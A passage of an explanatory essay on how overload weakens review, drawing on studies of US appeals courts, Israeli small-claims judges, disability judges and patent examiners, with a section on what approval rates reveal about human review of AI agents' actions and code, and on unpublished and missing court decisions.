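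The department then answered 1,615 comments and issued a final version on November 17, 2026, with changes that its abstract describes as minor. *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (Valdez, 2026) reports that this version restores default dismissal and the ten-day deadline. Six days later the Board abolished an exception for late appeals in extraordinary circumstances. *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the department had just invoked that exception in connection with the rule. The rule has also drawn criticism from outside the immigrants' rights movement. *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that the rule denies people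 a fair hearing.

### How many reviewers must agree before anyone looks closely

The Second Circuit let any one of three judges move a case to the full track, while the 2026 rule requires a majority of a fifteen-seat board. The difference is larger than it may seem. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, notices a serious fault in 30% of the items that have one and wrongly suspects a fault in 10% of sound items.

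| Who can send an item to the full track | Faulty items sent | Sound items sent |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 66% | 27% |
| At least eight of fifteen | 5% | Almost none |

If each reviewer notices 60% of the faults, a majority of fifteen will catch 79% of them, while at least one of three will catch 94%. A majority rule therefore works tolerably well when faults are easy to see but very badly when they are hard to see, as they often will be in a short filing with no transcript.

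Real reviewers are not independent. A Board member who spots a fault can tell the others, which would help the majority rule. Three judges who read the same staff draft may all miss the same fault, which would hurt the rule that lets any one of them act. Still, requiring agreement before anyone has studied the case gives the most weight to the members who have looked at it least. Letting any one reviewer act also sends some sound items to full review, and an institution with almost no spare capacity may be unable to handle the extra work.

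### What a high approval rate can show

A person who supervises an AI agent often works like a single Board member. When the agent asks to run a command or send a message, the person clicks "approve" without giving a reason. A programmer who merges an agent's code change without comment does the same. In both cases, the reviewer endorses the result but leaves no record of what they checked.

Companies can easily count these approvals, and a very high approval rate invites the argument that the Justice Department made about its 123 appeals, that there is little reason to keep asking people who almost never say no. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are faulty.

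| Reviewer | Faulty actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Approval rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 180 | 20 | 98% | 20 |
| Careless | 20 | 180 | 98% | 180 |
| Stops 2% at random | 4 | 196 | 98% | 196 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 200 |

The first three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one misses 20 faults and another 196. The reviewer who approves everything has a rate only two percentage points higher than the careful reviewer's. When faults are rare, good review and no review both produce approval rates near 100%.

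The rate becomes more useful once someone has estimated independently how many actions are faulty. Reviewers can't have stopped more faulty actions than the total number they stopped, so if A is the approval rate and f is the share of actions with a fault, the share of faults they caught is at most

(1 − A) / f

Reviewers approved 98% of actions, and 5% of all actions had faults, so they caught at most 40% of the faults. By the same calculation, if even 2% of the appeals to the Board should have succeeded on the merits, the Board sustained at most 11% of those, though it may have corrected others through remands.

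Code reviews have a similar complication. A reviewer may find a fault, ask the agent to correct it and then merge the second version. Most tallies will count this as an approval, so the merge rate makes the reviewer look more passive than they were. The rate can also mislead in the other direction if programmers throw away an agent's worst attempts before review. Counting how often reviewers merged the first version unchanged and without comment would come closer to measuring how much they intervened, but it would not show whether a silent reviewer had read the code.

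Comparing approval rates between kinds of action can also help show whether approval has become a habit. A user who approves 99% of requests to read a file may well be right to do so, because little can go wrong. If the same user approves 99% of requests to delete files, and takes no longer over them, approval has probably become a habit. Review can still be worthwhile when the user rarely refuses. If an agent proposes 500 actions a week and its user stops one, the approval rate is 99.8%, and whether the other 499 clicks were worthwhile depends mostly on what the stopped action would have done.

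When a reviewer merges code without comment, this saves time overall only if it saves the reviewer more time than it later adds for the people who maintain the software, as with the courts in the surge. Suppose a silent approval saves ten minutes per change, and each fault that gets through takes five hours to find and repair. If silent approval lets faults through in two more changes per hundred, it adds an average of six minutes of later work per change and still saves time. At four more per hundred, it adds twelve minutes and no longer saves time. Repairs may also take longer because the maintainer has no record of what the reviewer checked or why an odd-looking line seemed acceptable.

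A system that carries out an agent's proposal unless someone objects within a set time is similar to the Board's 2026 rule. Such a system never builds up a queue, and it will record very few objections if its reviewers are busy, asleep or on holiday. If several people must object to block a proposal, almost everything will probably go through, and managers will learn little about the agent from those approvals.

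## Whether overload weakens review of everything else

The surge took up the time of judges and staff who also decided contract disputes, copyright claims and civil rights suits. People who had never dealt with the immigration authorities may therefore have had their cases reviewed less carefully. Similarly, a software maintainer who has spent the morning on AI-written changes may read a trusted colleague's change less closely in the afternoon. Huang tested whether the surge weakened the courts' review of other cases.

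Judges had suspected for years that overload weakens review. John Gibbons, an appellate judge, wondered in 1989 whether courts had raised their output partly by deferring more to the trial courts they supervise. Richard Posner wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had increased such deference and might leave more errors uncorrected. Ten years later he thought the courts had absorbed the extra cases "relatively painlessly". In 2009 he joked that his own court's lighter workload might explain why it reversed so many decisions.

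Reversal rates fell nationally over the decades as caseloads rose, but the figures could not show whether busier judges reviewed appeals less carefully, because the mix of cases had changed too. Prisoners, for instance, had begun to appeal much more often. If their appeals were weaker than average, the reversal rate would have fallen even if judges had read every brief as closely as before.

### How Huang separated load from the mix of cases

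The surge raised the caseloads of the Second and Ninth Circuits by more than 40% and barely affected the other circuits. Huang excluded the immigration cases and studied civil appeals from the district courts, the federal trial courts, between late 1997 and September 2005. These appeals covered so many areas of law that a change in any one would have had little effect on the total. Huang also left out criminal and prisoner cases because new statutes and Supreme Court rulings were changing their outcomes during those years. Huang counted any decision that undid at least part of the lower court's ruling, including remands, as a reversal.

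The design compares two changes. Let F be the reversal rate in the flooded circuits and C the rate in the nine comparison circuits, each measured before and during the surge. Then

effect = (F during − F before) − (C during − C before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed in every circuit, such as a new federal law or a new president's choice of judges. It isolates the effect of the surge only if the two affected circuits would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the others. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the surge, so the estimate could be wrong if something else changed in those two circuits alone.

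Reverse causation is unlikely. A court's habits may ordinarily affect how many people appeal to it, but this surge began with the Attorney General's order to clear a backlog, and it surprised the judges. The petitions went mostly to two circuits because about three quarters of the cases began before immigration judges there. They also went straight from the Board to the appeals courts, so they could not have changed the quality of the civil rulings under appeal by crowding the district courts.

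### Four fewer reversals per hundred appeals

Three years into the surge in immigration cases, the reversal rate in civil appeals was about four percentage points lower than Huang would otherwise have expected. From 1999 to 2001, it had averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Per 1,000 civil appeals, reversals fell from roughly 100 to 62 in the Second Circuit and from 130 to about 90 in the Ninth. Almost none of the appellants who lost that chance of a reversal would have known that immigration cases had anything to do with it.

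Huang repeated the estimate on two narrower groups of cases. Staff handle pro se appeals differently, so a change in how staff worked could have caused the result. The surge had also pulled many government lawyers into immigration work, which might have affected the government's other cases.

| Civil appeals included | Fall in the Second Circuit (percentage points) | Fall in the Ninth Circuit (percentage points) |
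|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.9–4.2 |
| Only those in which every party had a lawyer | 4.8–5.1 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Also leaving out cases with the federal government as a party | 6.0–6.7 | 3.6–4.0 |

The ranges depend on whether Huang allowed six months or a year for the surge to take effect. The fall appears in both groups, so neither explanation can account for it. Some of the larger falls may reflect higher starting rates, since appeals with lawyers succeed more often.

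Reversal rates in the two circuits had been rising just before the surge. If that rise would have continued, the shortfall was more than five points. Huang preferred the smaller figure because part of the rise was a recovery from an earlier crisis in the Second Circuit.

The main estimates have standard errors of about one point, which would put the true effect between about 1.5 and 6 points. That range may be too narrow, because the usual methods tend to overstate precision when only two of eleven circuits receive the treatment. As a cruder check, no other single circuit showed the same pattern. An unrelated cause that affected two of the eleven circuits at random would have affected this pair only once in 55 times.

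### The vacancy crisis and other explanations

Huang's second test used the earlier crisis, in which the court lost judges instead of gaining cases. Between January 1996 and March 1998, four of the Second Circuit's judges left regular active service and one died, while the Senate held up their replacements. With five of thirteen seats empty, the chief judge declared a judicial emergency. Four new judges arrived between June and October 1998. As in the first test, the reversal rate fell while the seats were empty and recovered sharply after the new judges arrived.

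The recovery in reversals makes a political explanation unlikely. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and President Clinton appointed all four newcomers, so the court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they rose again. A change in legal doctrine could explain the pattern only if doctrine swung one way and then back within about two years.

The neighboring Third Circuit, in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had fourteen judgeships to the Second Circuit's thirteen and gained judges appointed by George W. Bush at about the same pace. Its reversals stayed level through both episodes. The fall in reversals in the flooded circuits grew as the surge went on, whereas any direct effect of the disruption to work in New York from the attacks of September 11, 2001 should have been sudden and then faded. The number of civil appeals in the flooded circuits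 declined slowly, as it did elsewhere.

This makes a good case that the surge lowered the reversal rate, but it does not provide a rule for predicting the effect of another surge. Huang warned against assuming that the same rise in cases will always produce the same fall in reversals, because cases differ in how many hours they take and courts differ in how they absorb extra work. A court may also be able to cope with extra cases only up to a certain point. An institution whose intake has risen by 20% therefore cannot forecast the effect by halving Huang's figure.

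The data also do not show what happened inside the courts or identify individual judges. Staff may have taken over more of the work, or judges may have heard fewer arguments and called in more visiting colleagues. Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the Second Circuit, suggested several such possibilities to Huang but thought it unlikely that judges had consciously changed their behavior.

### Why nobody seemed to notice

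Appeals courts follow formal rules, called standards of review, for how much to defer to lower courts. They normally decide questions of law afresh (*de novo*) but leave a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless they see a clear error. Every appellant's brief must name the standard that applies to each issue, and courts restate the standards in nearly every opinion.

Judges can apply the same standard of review and still differ in how hard they look for errors. If two judges honestly apply the clear-error standard, one with ten hours for a case will probably find more clear errors than one with two. Hurried judges can also reject an argument without deciding whether it was right, by ruling that the lawyer failed to raise it properly at trial. Such rulings tend to hurt appellants, because they are the ones who had to object in time.

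Huang calls the result a "silent split", in which two circuits state the same standard but apply it with different force because one is busier. The Supreme Court mostly looks for circuits that state different rules, so it is unlikely to catch this difference. The Second Circuit may also have been changing one standard openly, and a higher court can at least read and correct an announced change. In 2001 the Second Circuit still said it reviewed mixed questions of law and fact afresh, but by 2005 some of its civil opinions allowed more deference, depending on the question.

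If litigants had known that their chances had dropped by a third, some should have decided that an appeal was no longer worth the money. Yet there was no sign of this in the number of civil appeals, even during the vacancy crisis, which the chief judge had announced publicly. Someone researching an appeal in 2005 would have found mostly decisions from before the surge. Experience would not have helped much either, because a law firm with twenty appeals a year in the Second Circuit would have gone from about two reversals a year to a little over one, which is well within ordinary luck. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reversal rate from 10% to 6.2% would require comparing about 800 appeals from before the surge with 800 from during it.

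### Whether deferring more was sensible

Fewer reversals would be no loss if the courts had been reversing too often before. They could also be a sensible response to overload. Calvert Magruder, an appellate judge writing in 1958, thought that trial judges might be as good lawyers as the judges above them, and that appeals judges had a better chance of being right mainly because "we have more time for reflection and study". A court that loses this time loses much of its advantage, so it may do better to trust the trial judge more. Huang calls this adaptive deference and sees a dilemma in it, because ordering an overloaded court to reverse as often as before might make it introduce errors instead of correcting them.

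A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions below are wrong.

| Appeals court | Reversals | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Cases ending wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough time | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Short of time, reverses as often | 100 | 65 | 35 | 70 |
| Short of time, defers more | 62 | 57 | 5 | 48 |

The hurried court does better if it defers, but it still leaves more than twice as many cases wrongly decided as a court with enough time. Deference can therefore be the best response to overload and still come with a serious loss of accuracy. Showing that it is the best response helps answer critics who blame the judges, but is a much weaker reply to those who want Congress to add judges.

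Judge Ruggero Aldisert suggested a less flattering reason for the change: reversing takes a long, researched opinion, and affirming does not. A court that affirms to save this effort is not weighing its own chance of being wrong. Huang notes that the dilemma may be milder in that case, since the judges may have seen errors they did not have time to write up.

Looking at which kinds of reversals declined might show which account is right, though reversal rates alone cannot. If judges were deferring sensibly, reversals should have declined most on matters where the trial judge had an advantage, such as witness credibility, and least on pure questions of law. If they were taking shortcuts, more of their opinions should have rejected arguments because they were raised too late, because any error was harmless, or on other grounds that avoid the merits. Huang proposed looking for such rulings.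 The most direct test, which nobody has run for the surge, would be to have judges with plenty of time reread a random set of affirmed appeals from before and during it, without knowing which period each came from. If they found more uncorrected errors in the later appeals, the courts had become less accurate.

Even without that evidence, one can object that the change treated people unequally. Whether or not the missing reversals would have been correct, some people lost appeals they would have won a few years earlier or in a less busy circuit, and no court had given a reason for treating them differently.

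### Israeli judges with fewer cases

Other researchers have studied reviewers whose workload changed for reasons outside their control. In *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, Engel and Weinshall (2020) studied judges whose caseloads fell. In 2012 Israel appointed six senior registrars, who can decide small civil cases, to try out evening hearings in two of its six magistrate's court districts. Officials chose those districts because their courthouses were in convenient places that already had security guards after hours. The appointments cut each judge's civil caseload in those districts by about 14%, and the judges had no reason to think anyone was testing the effect of caseloads.

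Engel and Weinshall compared about 1,900 small claims that ended in 2011 or 2014, leaving out those that the new registrars decided. The parties in small claims normally have no lawyers, and the courts assign the cases to judges more or less at random.

| Small claims | Two districts with new registrars, 2011 → 2014 | Four other districts, 2011 → 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
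| Judge heard a witness | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
| Average length of ruling, in pages | 1.42 → 2.48 | 1.62 → 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won everything claimed | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Share of the claimed sum that plaintiffs recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

Judges evidently spent the extra time on their cases, and plaintiffs benefited. After subtracting the change in the other districts, plaintiffs' rate of complete victory rose by 18 percentage points and the share they recovered rose by 13. Huang uses the same calculation, but Engel and Weinshall do not treat their study as a standard difference-in-differences. The registrars arrived over several months and judges' calendars were full half a year ahead, so there was no clear date on which the caseload fell.

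The size of the effect is a little hard to believe. A 14% cut in caseload gives a judge about 16% more time per case, yet complete victories nearly tripled. Engel and Weinshall suggest that the program may have hit a "sweet spot", with judges previously just short of the time they needed to hear a case properly. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out some other change in those two districts. They do not claim that the new outcomes were more often correct, and they could not use appeals to check because only two cases in their sample were appealed.

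Their result also bears on an older argument about whether adding judges helps. They cite a 2004 study by Beenstock and Haitovsky, which found that Israeli judges handled more cases when their caseloads were higher. A count of finished cases doesn't show how judges resolved them, but on that measure alone, new appointments look like a waste of money if judges speed up to meet demand. In the two Israeli districts, having fewer cases per judge did not measurably shorten proceedings, so a manager who looked only at speed would have missed the change in who won.

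### Disability judges and patent examiners

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Social Security Administration had told its disability judges in 2007 to complete 500 to 700 cases a year. The agency had not documented how it chose that target or formally reviewed it since. The judges' association went to court over the target, and the two sides disputed whether it pushed judges to grant more claims. That effect is plausible because a claimant who wins has little reason to appeal, so a grant may need less explanation than a denial. In *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (2015), the Seventh Circuit accepted that, beyond some point, a higher quota leads a worker to spend less time on each task, but it described the aim of the quota as speed.

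The best evidence suggests that judges grant fewer claims when their caseloads rise. Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, studied what happened when one of these judges retired. The remaining judges issued 5% more decisions for six months, and the share in favor of claimants fell by 1%. That is a small change for any one judge, but Shumway and Wilson calculate that because of it, 16,600 people in their sample did not receive benefits they would otherwise have received. They held the mix of cases fixed, so weaker claims do not explain the fall. The effect may be small because two pressures partly cancel. A hurried judge may miss evidence that would prove a claim, but may also prefer to grant claims because those decisions are easier to write.

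Patent examiners who are short of time err the other way, toward granting. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it must grant it. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using the fact that the patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. For simple tools, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

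Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. The same examiner's grant rate rose by 17.9 percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. *Is the Time Allocated* therefore provides evidence about the mechanism, which Huang lacked.

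Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so the 17.9 points may include other effects. Senior examiners have more experience, higher pay and less supervision. But examiners also get raises without promotion, which let Frakes and Wasserman separate the effects of pay and experience from the effect of time. Grant rates already rose by 2.9 points at the first promotion, which doesn't change supervision. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes their estimate that halving an examiner's time raises grant rates by as much as 9 to 19 points.

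The adaptive-deference reply applies here too, because junior examiners might reject too many good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assumed in 2014 that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and later work gives that assumption some support. According to *The Patent Lottery* (2026), they reported in 2017 that the additional patents were of below-average quality. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), they found that current time limits lead the office to issue low-quality patents on secondary features of drugs. This is the closest any of these researchers have come to showing that reviewers with less time make worse decisions, not just different ones. But *The Patent Lottery* points out that only one examiner decides each application, so nobody sees what another would have decided.

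| Study | Change in workload | Change in outcomes | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Caseload up more than 40% | Reversals down about 4 points | Ruling below stands |
| Engel and Weinshall | Caseload down about 14% | Complete victories up 18 points | Plaintiff gets nothing |
| Shumway and Wilson | Decisions up 5% | Favorable share down 1% | Claimant gets nothing |
| Frakes and Wasserman | Hours per application roughly halved | Grants up 17.9 points | Applicant gets a patent |

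In the three American studies, reviewers with less time produced more of the default outcome, even though the default favors the applicant at the patent office and goes against the appellant or claimant in the appeals courts and disability hearings. The Israeli result only partly fits this pattern. Judges with more time awarded plaintiffs a larger share of their claims, but Engel and Weinshall found no significant change in how often plaintiffs won at least something. The effects also differ too much in size to support a general formula. A 40% rise in caseload cut reversals by roughly a third, while a 5% rise in decisions cut disability awards by only 1%. The Israeli effect was larger than either in proportion to the change in workload.

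Huang's study is also the only one of the four that cleanly shows overload spreading from one kind of case to another. The disability and patent studies measured the same kind of work that had become more hurried. The Israeli registrars took over some small claims as well as other civil cases, so the remaining small claims were part of the work that had become lighter.

### Referees and code reviewers

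No published study appears to isolate the effect of AI-driven volume on the decisions of scientific referees or code reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites *Organization Science* and the ICLR conference as evidence that growing output puts pressure on review. But the journal roughly doubled its number of editors and kept the load per person steady, so its experience cannot show what overloaded reviewers do.

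The ICLR evidence comes from a 2026 study by Knight. Submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards, and in a sample of 18,787 submissions, acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. Knight suggests that tired or hurried referees could explain this, as could AI-polished prose, which makes weak papers harder to recognise however much time a referee has. The weaker link between acceptance and citations does not distinguish between these explanations.

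Counts of reviews don't help much either. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about four each. These totals don't show that any reviewer's load had risen, according to the paper, and a proper estimate would need data on assignments, reviewers' time, the checks they had to make and the papers themselves. In interviews for *Beyond Detection* (2026), reviewers described heavy loads, and one mentioned 8 to 15 papers per committee member for a single conference. They also said the strain began long before generative AI.

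AI makes Huang's method harder to apply because it adds submissions, changes how authors write the rest, and helps some referees write their reviews. There may therefore be no unaffected category to measure and no unflooded conference to compare. Software may offer a better opportunity. If AI-written vulnerability reports flooded some projects and not others, and the same maintainers also reviewed code from long-standing contributors, a researcher could compare how those contributors' changes fared in both groups of projects, before and during the flood. Faults in code often come to light later, when a program fails or someone has to repair it, so the study could also count the missed errors that Huang could not observe.

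## Writing reasons and keeping records

Huang showed that judges in the flooded circuits reversed less often, but could not show why. A judge's written explanation is the usual evidence of how they reached a decision, and the courts had been cutting back on explanations since the 1960s. A person who reviews an AI agent's work by clicking "approve" leaves even less evidence of how they decided.

### What written reasons do

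Writing reasons can expose the writer's own mistakes. Judges say a decision "just won't write" when they try to set out the steps to a result they thought was right and find that the steps don't support it. McAlister (2020), in *Downright Indifference*, gives the example of a prisoner named Welch, who argued without a lawyer that a recent Supreme Court ruling applied to his sentence. The Eleventh Circuit refused to let him appeal and gave no reasons, although it could refuse only if the answer was beyond debate. In 2016 the Supreme Court decided, by seven votes to one, that he was right about the ruling. A judge who had tried to explain why the answer was beyond debate might have noticed reasonable grounds for disagreement.

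One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Writing reasons disciplines only the writer, who on the fast track is usually a staff attorney. A judge may also decide by intuition and invent the reasons afterwards, an objection that McAlister takes from the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen.

Reasons also help the losing party see whether anyone considered their argument. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people judge a procedure partly by whether they had a say and were treated with respect, whatever the outcome. Scott Barclay interviewed 125 people about their civil appeals and found that many expected to lose but wanted a court to take their story seriously. But laypeople in an experiment by Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich preferred a decision with no reasons to one with a curt reason, and hardly cared about the reasoning when they agreed with the result. They had no case of their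 own at stake, but the finding suggests that giving a stock phrase may be worse than giving no reason.

Written reasons help the next person with the same problem as well as the parties. A prisoner who can read why an argument has failed twenty times may decide not to raise it. Reasons also let outsiders test how a court reached its decision. A higher court can reject a bad reason, but not if the lower court wrote only "affirmed".

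### One week in the Fourth Circuit

McAlister counted 104 decisions that the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued in the first week of October 2016. Two set precedents, and three followed oral argument. People without lawyers had brought 69 of the appeals, and in 48 of those (70%) the court either adopted the trial court's reasons or said it had found no error. It did the same in only three of the 35 appeals with lawyers. The court dismissed eleven of the appeals without lawyers on procedural grounds, and it gave a reason each time.

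McAlister sorts unpublished decisions into four types, by how much the court explained and whether it heard argument.

- A *publishable* decision has everything a precedent has except the status. In *Austin v. Plumley*, the Fourth Circuit heard argument and ruled for a prisoner in eighteen pages, on a question it called new, with one judge dissenting. Justice Clarence Thomas later wrote that it was hard to see why the court had not published it, except to avoid making binding law.
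- A *memo* decision is short but answers the appeal. The Eleventh Circuit told Martha Edgerton, who had lost a discrimination suit against her employer and appealed without a lawyer, what counts as a hostile workplace and why the incidents she described were too mild and too rare.
- An *avoidant* decision follows full argument and then explains almost nothing. In *Henry v. City of Mt. Dora*, the Eleventh Circuit faced a question that had split the other circuits six to four. More than a year after argument, it reported that it had found no reversible error.
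- A *Kafkaesque* decision, named after the novelist of faceless officialdom, comes without argument or an answer. The Fourth Circuit told Anthony Perry that it had reviewed the record and affirmed "for the reasons stated by the district court". He asked for his filing fee back.

McAlister does not think Perry had a good case. The objection is that Perry appealed because he thought the trial court's reasons were wrong, so repeating them did not answer him. Before 1971, the Fourth Circuit and its predecessor used this formula in 21 reported decisions. Since then, the court has used it more than 22,500 times.

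Much of this does not appear in official statistics. In the year to September 2018, the Eighth Circuit reported that half its decisions on the merits came "without comment", and the Fourth Circuit reported none. The two courts were evidently counting different things, since the Eighth Circuit's standard text is hardly shorter than the one Perry received.

By leaving a decision unexplained, the court saves the time judges would spend checking and agreeing on an explanation. McAlister thinks this saving is small, because a staff attorney has usually written a memorandum with the reasons in it. But judges who are content to rely on a private memorandum may want to edit it heavily before it goes out under their names. Suppose one judge needs half an hour for this and the other two need ten minutes each. Explaining the 48 unexplained decisions would then take 40 hours a week, or a little under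 three hours for each of the Fourth Circuit's fifteen judgeships. That is real extra work, but a court could manage it in an ordinary week.

### Why the emergency measure stayed

The share of unpublished decisions kept rising after the surge in appeals began to subside in 2005, reaching a record 88.7% in 2016. McAlister found no correlation from 1997 to 2018 between the number of appeals and the share of decisions left unpublished.

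Differences between circuits tell a slightly different story. These are some of the figures for the year to September 2018.

| Court of appeals | Appeals per judgeship | Decisions unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | 94 | 60.9% |
| Tenth Circuit | 153 | 80.0% |
| First Circuit | 208 | 63.6% |
| Third Circuit | 210 | 90.8% |
| Seventh Circuit | 256 | 63.7% |
| Fourth Circuit | 284 | 93.9% |
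| Eleventh Circuit | 491 | 92.8% |

McAlister names the Third, Fourth and Sixth Circuits as courts that publish very little although their loads are manageable compared with those of the Fifth and the Eleventh. The First Circuit had almost the same load as the Third and published about four times as large a share of its decisions. Across all twelve circuits, however, busier courts do tend to publish less. The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6, or 0.5 without the D.C. Circuit and its unusual docket. Together with the national trend, this suggests that courts publish less when their load rises and do not reverse the change when it falls.

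The emergency may not have been over in 2018, when judges still had about 300 appeals per judgeship, compared with 392 at the peak and 57 in 1960. McAlister also allows that cases may have become more complex. Pro se appeals, which courts rarely decide in published opinions, made up a growing share of the total, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Seventh Circuit had one of the highest pro se shares and still published more than a third of its decisions.

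Some of the saved time seems to have gone into the remaining published opinions. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that the average published opinion grew by more than 3,000 words in about thirty years, while unpublished decisions stayed at around 1,000. Once judges are used to writing at that length, a modest fall in appeals does not give them spare time. Central staff will also keep preparing fast-track cases unless someone gives them other work.

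No one was responsible for ending the practice of leaving decisions unpublished, either. It began partly because law libraries were running out of shelf space, a problem that computers solved decades ago. In 1974 the Judicial Conference let each circuit keep its own publication plan, comparing the circuits to "legal laboratories" that needed more time to gather experience. It set no date for judging the results, and there is still no national rule on which decisions to publish.

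An institution that lets its reviewers skip writing reasons could specify in the same rule when that permission ends, based on the coverage ratio (reviewer hours available divided by hours needed). Reviewers might stop writing reasons when the ratio falls below 1 and resume once it has stayed above 1.1 for six months. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the rule from switching on and off every few weeks. The hours needed must come from a fixed standard, because otherwise reviewers who spend more time on their favorite items will make the overload look permanent.

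The Judicial Conference has a benchmark of 255 cases per judge. If courts had been allowed to omit reasons only above that number, the D.C., Tenth, First and Third Circuits would have had to explain all their decisions in 2018, and the Seventh would have missed the cutoff by one case per judge.

A closing date is cruder than a trigger but works even if nobody measures the load. The permission lapses after a year unless the head of the institution renews it and publishes the current figures. A closing date matters most when the load keeps growing, as it may with AI output, because a trigger would then never end the permission. With a date, someone would at least have to say openly that the lower standard had become the normal one. Renewal can become a formality too, so it would be better decided by someone who does not benefit from the time saved.

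### Which appeals end in a published opinion

Brown and colleagues spent six years trying to find out what the unpublished decisions contain. They analyzed official data on 419,784 appeals from 2008 to 2018, which include each case's type and outcome but not the text of the decision. They also drew 2,000 case numbers at random from six circuits, and more than twenty research assistants coded the decisions they could find. Their survey of the circuits received seven replies.

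| Type of appeal | Share with a published opinion |
|---|---|
| All appeals | 16.2% |
| Both sides had lawyers | 26.2% |
| Only the appellant had no lawyer | 2.1% |
| Only the opponent had no lawyer | 26.2% |
| From the Board of Immigration Appeals | 6.3% |
| Civil, brought by prisoners | 5.3% |
| Civil, United States had brought the original suit | 37.9% |
| Prisoner's challenge to a death sentence | 62% |

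The gap between people with and without lawyers is very large, but we can't conclude from these figures that courts neglected anyone. An appeal without a lawyer may raise fewer new questions, or argue them too poorly for any judge to want to make law from it. The prisoners' figure is also low partly because it includes brief refusals of permission to appeal, and it rises to 9.4% without them. When Brown and colleagues set aside appeals by prisoners, immigrants and people without lawyers, 70% of the remaining decisions were still unpublished.

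Other results suggest that judges use publication roughly as the rules intend. They published 46% of reversals and 16% of affirmances, which makes sense if there is more to learn from a reversal. But they left 24,369 full or partial reversals unpublished in ten years. In each of those cases, a trial court had made a mistake that mattered, and other trial courts were less likely to hear about it.

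Dissents appeared in only about 1% of the unpublished decisions in the sample. This suggests that the cases were easy, unless judges sometimes agree to a result on condition that it sets no precedent, a possibility that Brown and colleagues raise but cannot test. An older study of labor law appeals, Deborah Merritt and James Brudney's *Stalking Secret Law* (2001), makes that possibility harder to dismiss. It found that results in unpublished decisions varied with the judges' political party, which should not have happened if the law had settled those cases as clearly as the fast track assumes.

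The Supreme Court agreed to review 122 of these decisions between 2001 and 2018 and ruled on the merits in 115. In 77 of the 115, the lower court had applied an existing precedent, so the dispute was about an earlier, published opinion. Sixteen contained what Brown and colleagues call clear errors. Four gave essentially no reasons, and the Court overturned all four. The Court tends to choose cases it wants to correct, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the error rate in the hundreds of thousands of decisions it never reviewed.

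### Decisions that nobody can find

Brown and colleagues found the text of just over 1,400 of their 2,000 sampled cases. McAlister's *Missing Decisions* (2021) compared the number of decisions that courts reported with the number in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law, the databases American lawyers rely on. Of about 34,000 decisions in one year, nearly 10,000 (27%) were missing from the databases. In some years the share was as high as 40%.

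One of them was *Jones v. Gelb*. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him repeatedly while he sat on the ground in full restraints after knee surgery. In 2017 the First Circuit ruled that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously, and it cited other circuits' decisions in support. Prisoners rarely win such appeals, yet this decision was in none of the three databases.

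Legal databases are missing some federal appeals decisions because of how courts label them, though no one set out to hide them. When a court labels a ruling an "opinion", it is free to download and the databases collect it. When the court labels the same text a "judgment", it stays in PACER, the federal courts' electronic filing system, which charges fees that the databases do not routinely pay. Even the databases' staff did not know about the gap. A Westlaw representative had assured researchers that missing appeals decisions would be very rare.

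In *Invisible Adjudication* (2018), Michael Kagan, Rebecca Gill and Fatma Marouf reported that Westlaw lacked many of the unpublished decisions in immigration appeals, and in some circuits most of them. Lexis had more but still lacked a large number. McAlister notes that criminal defendants, noncitizens and people without lawyers seem to be overrepresented among the missing decisions. A researcher who samples from a commercial database will therefore see too few decisions from the track on which courts give cases the least attention.

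### Kozinski's defence of the short decision

Judge Kozinski, the best-known defender of these practices, made a serious argument for them. He took twenty or thirty drafts to finish a published opinion, and sometimes fifty or sixty, because every phrase might bind someone later. No court could do that for every appeal. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), he wrote for the Ninth Circuit that if lawyers could cite unpublished decisions, judges would have to treat those decisions as "mini-opinions" and would have less time for precedents and for keeping the circuit's law consistent. In a 2004 letter he added that many cases are badly argued, and that a precedent rejecting a promising idea because the first person to raise it argued it poorly may rule it out for everyone.

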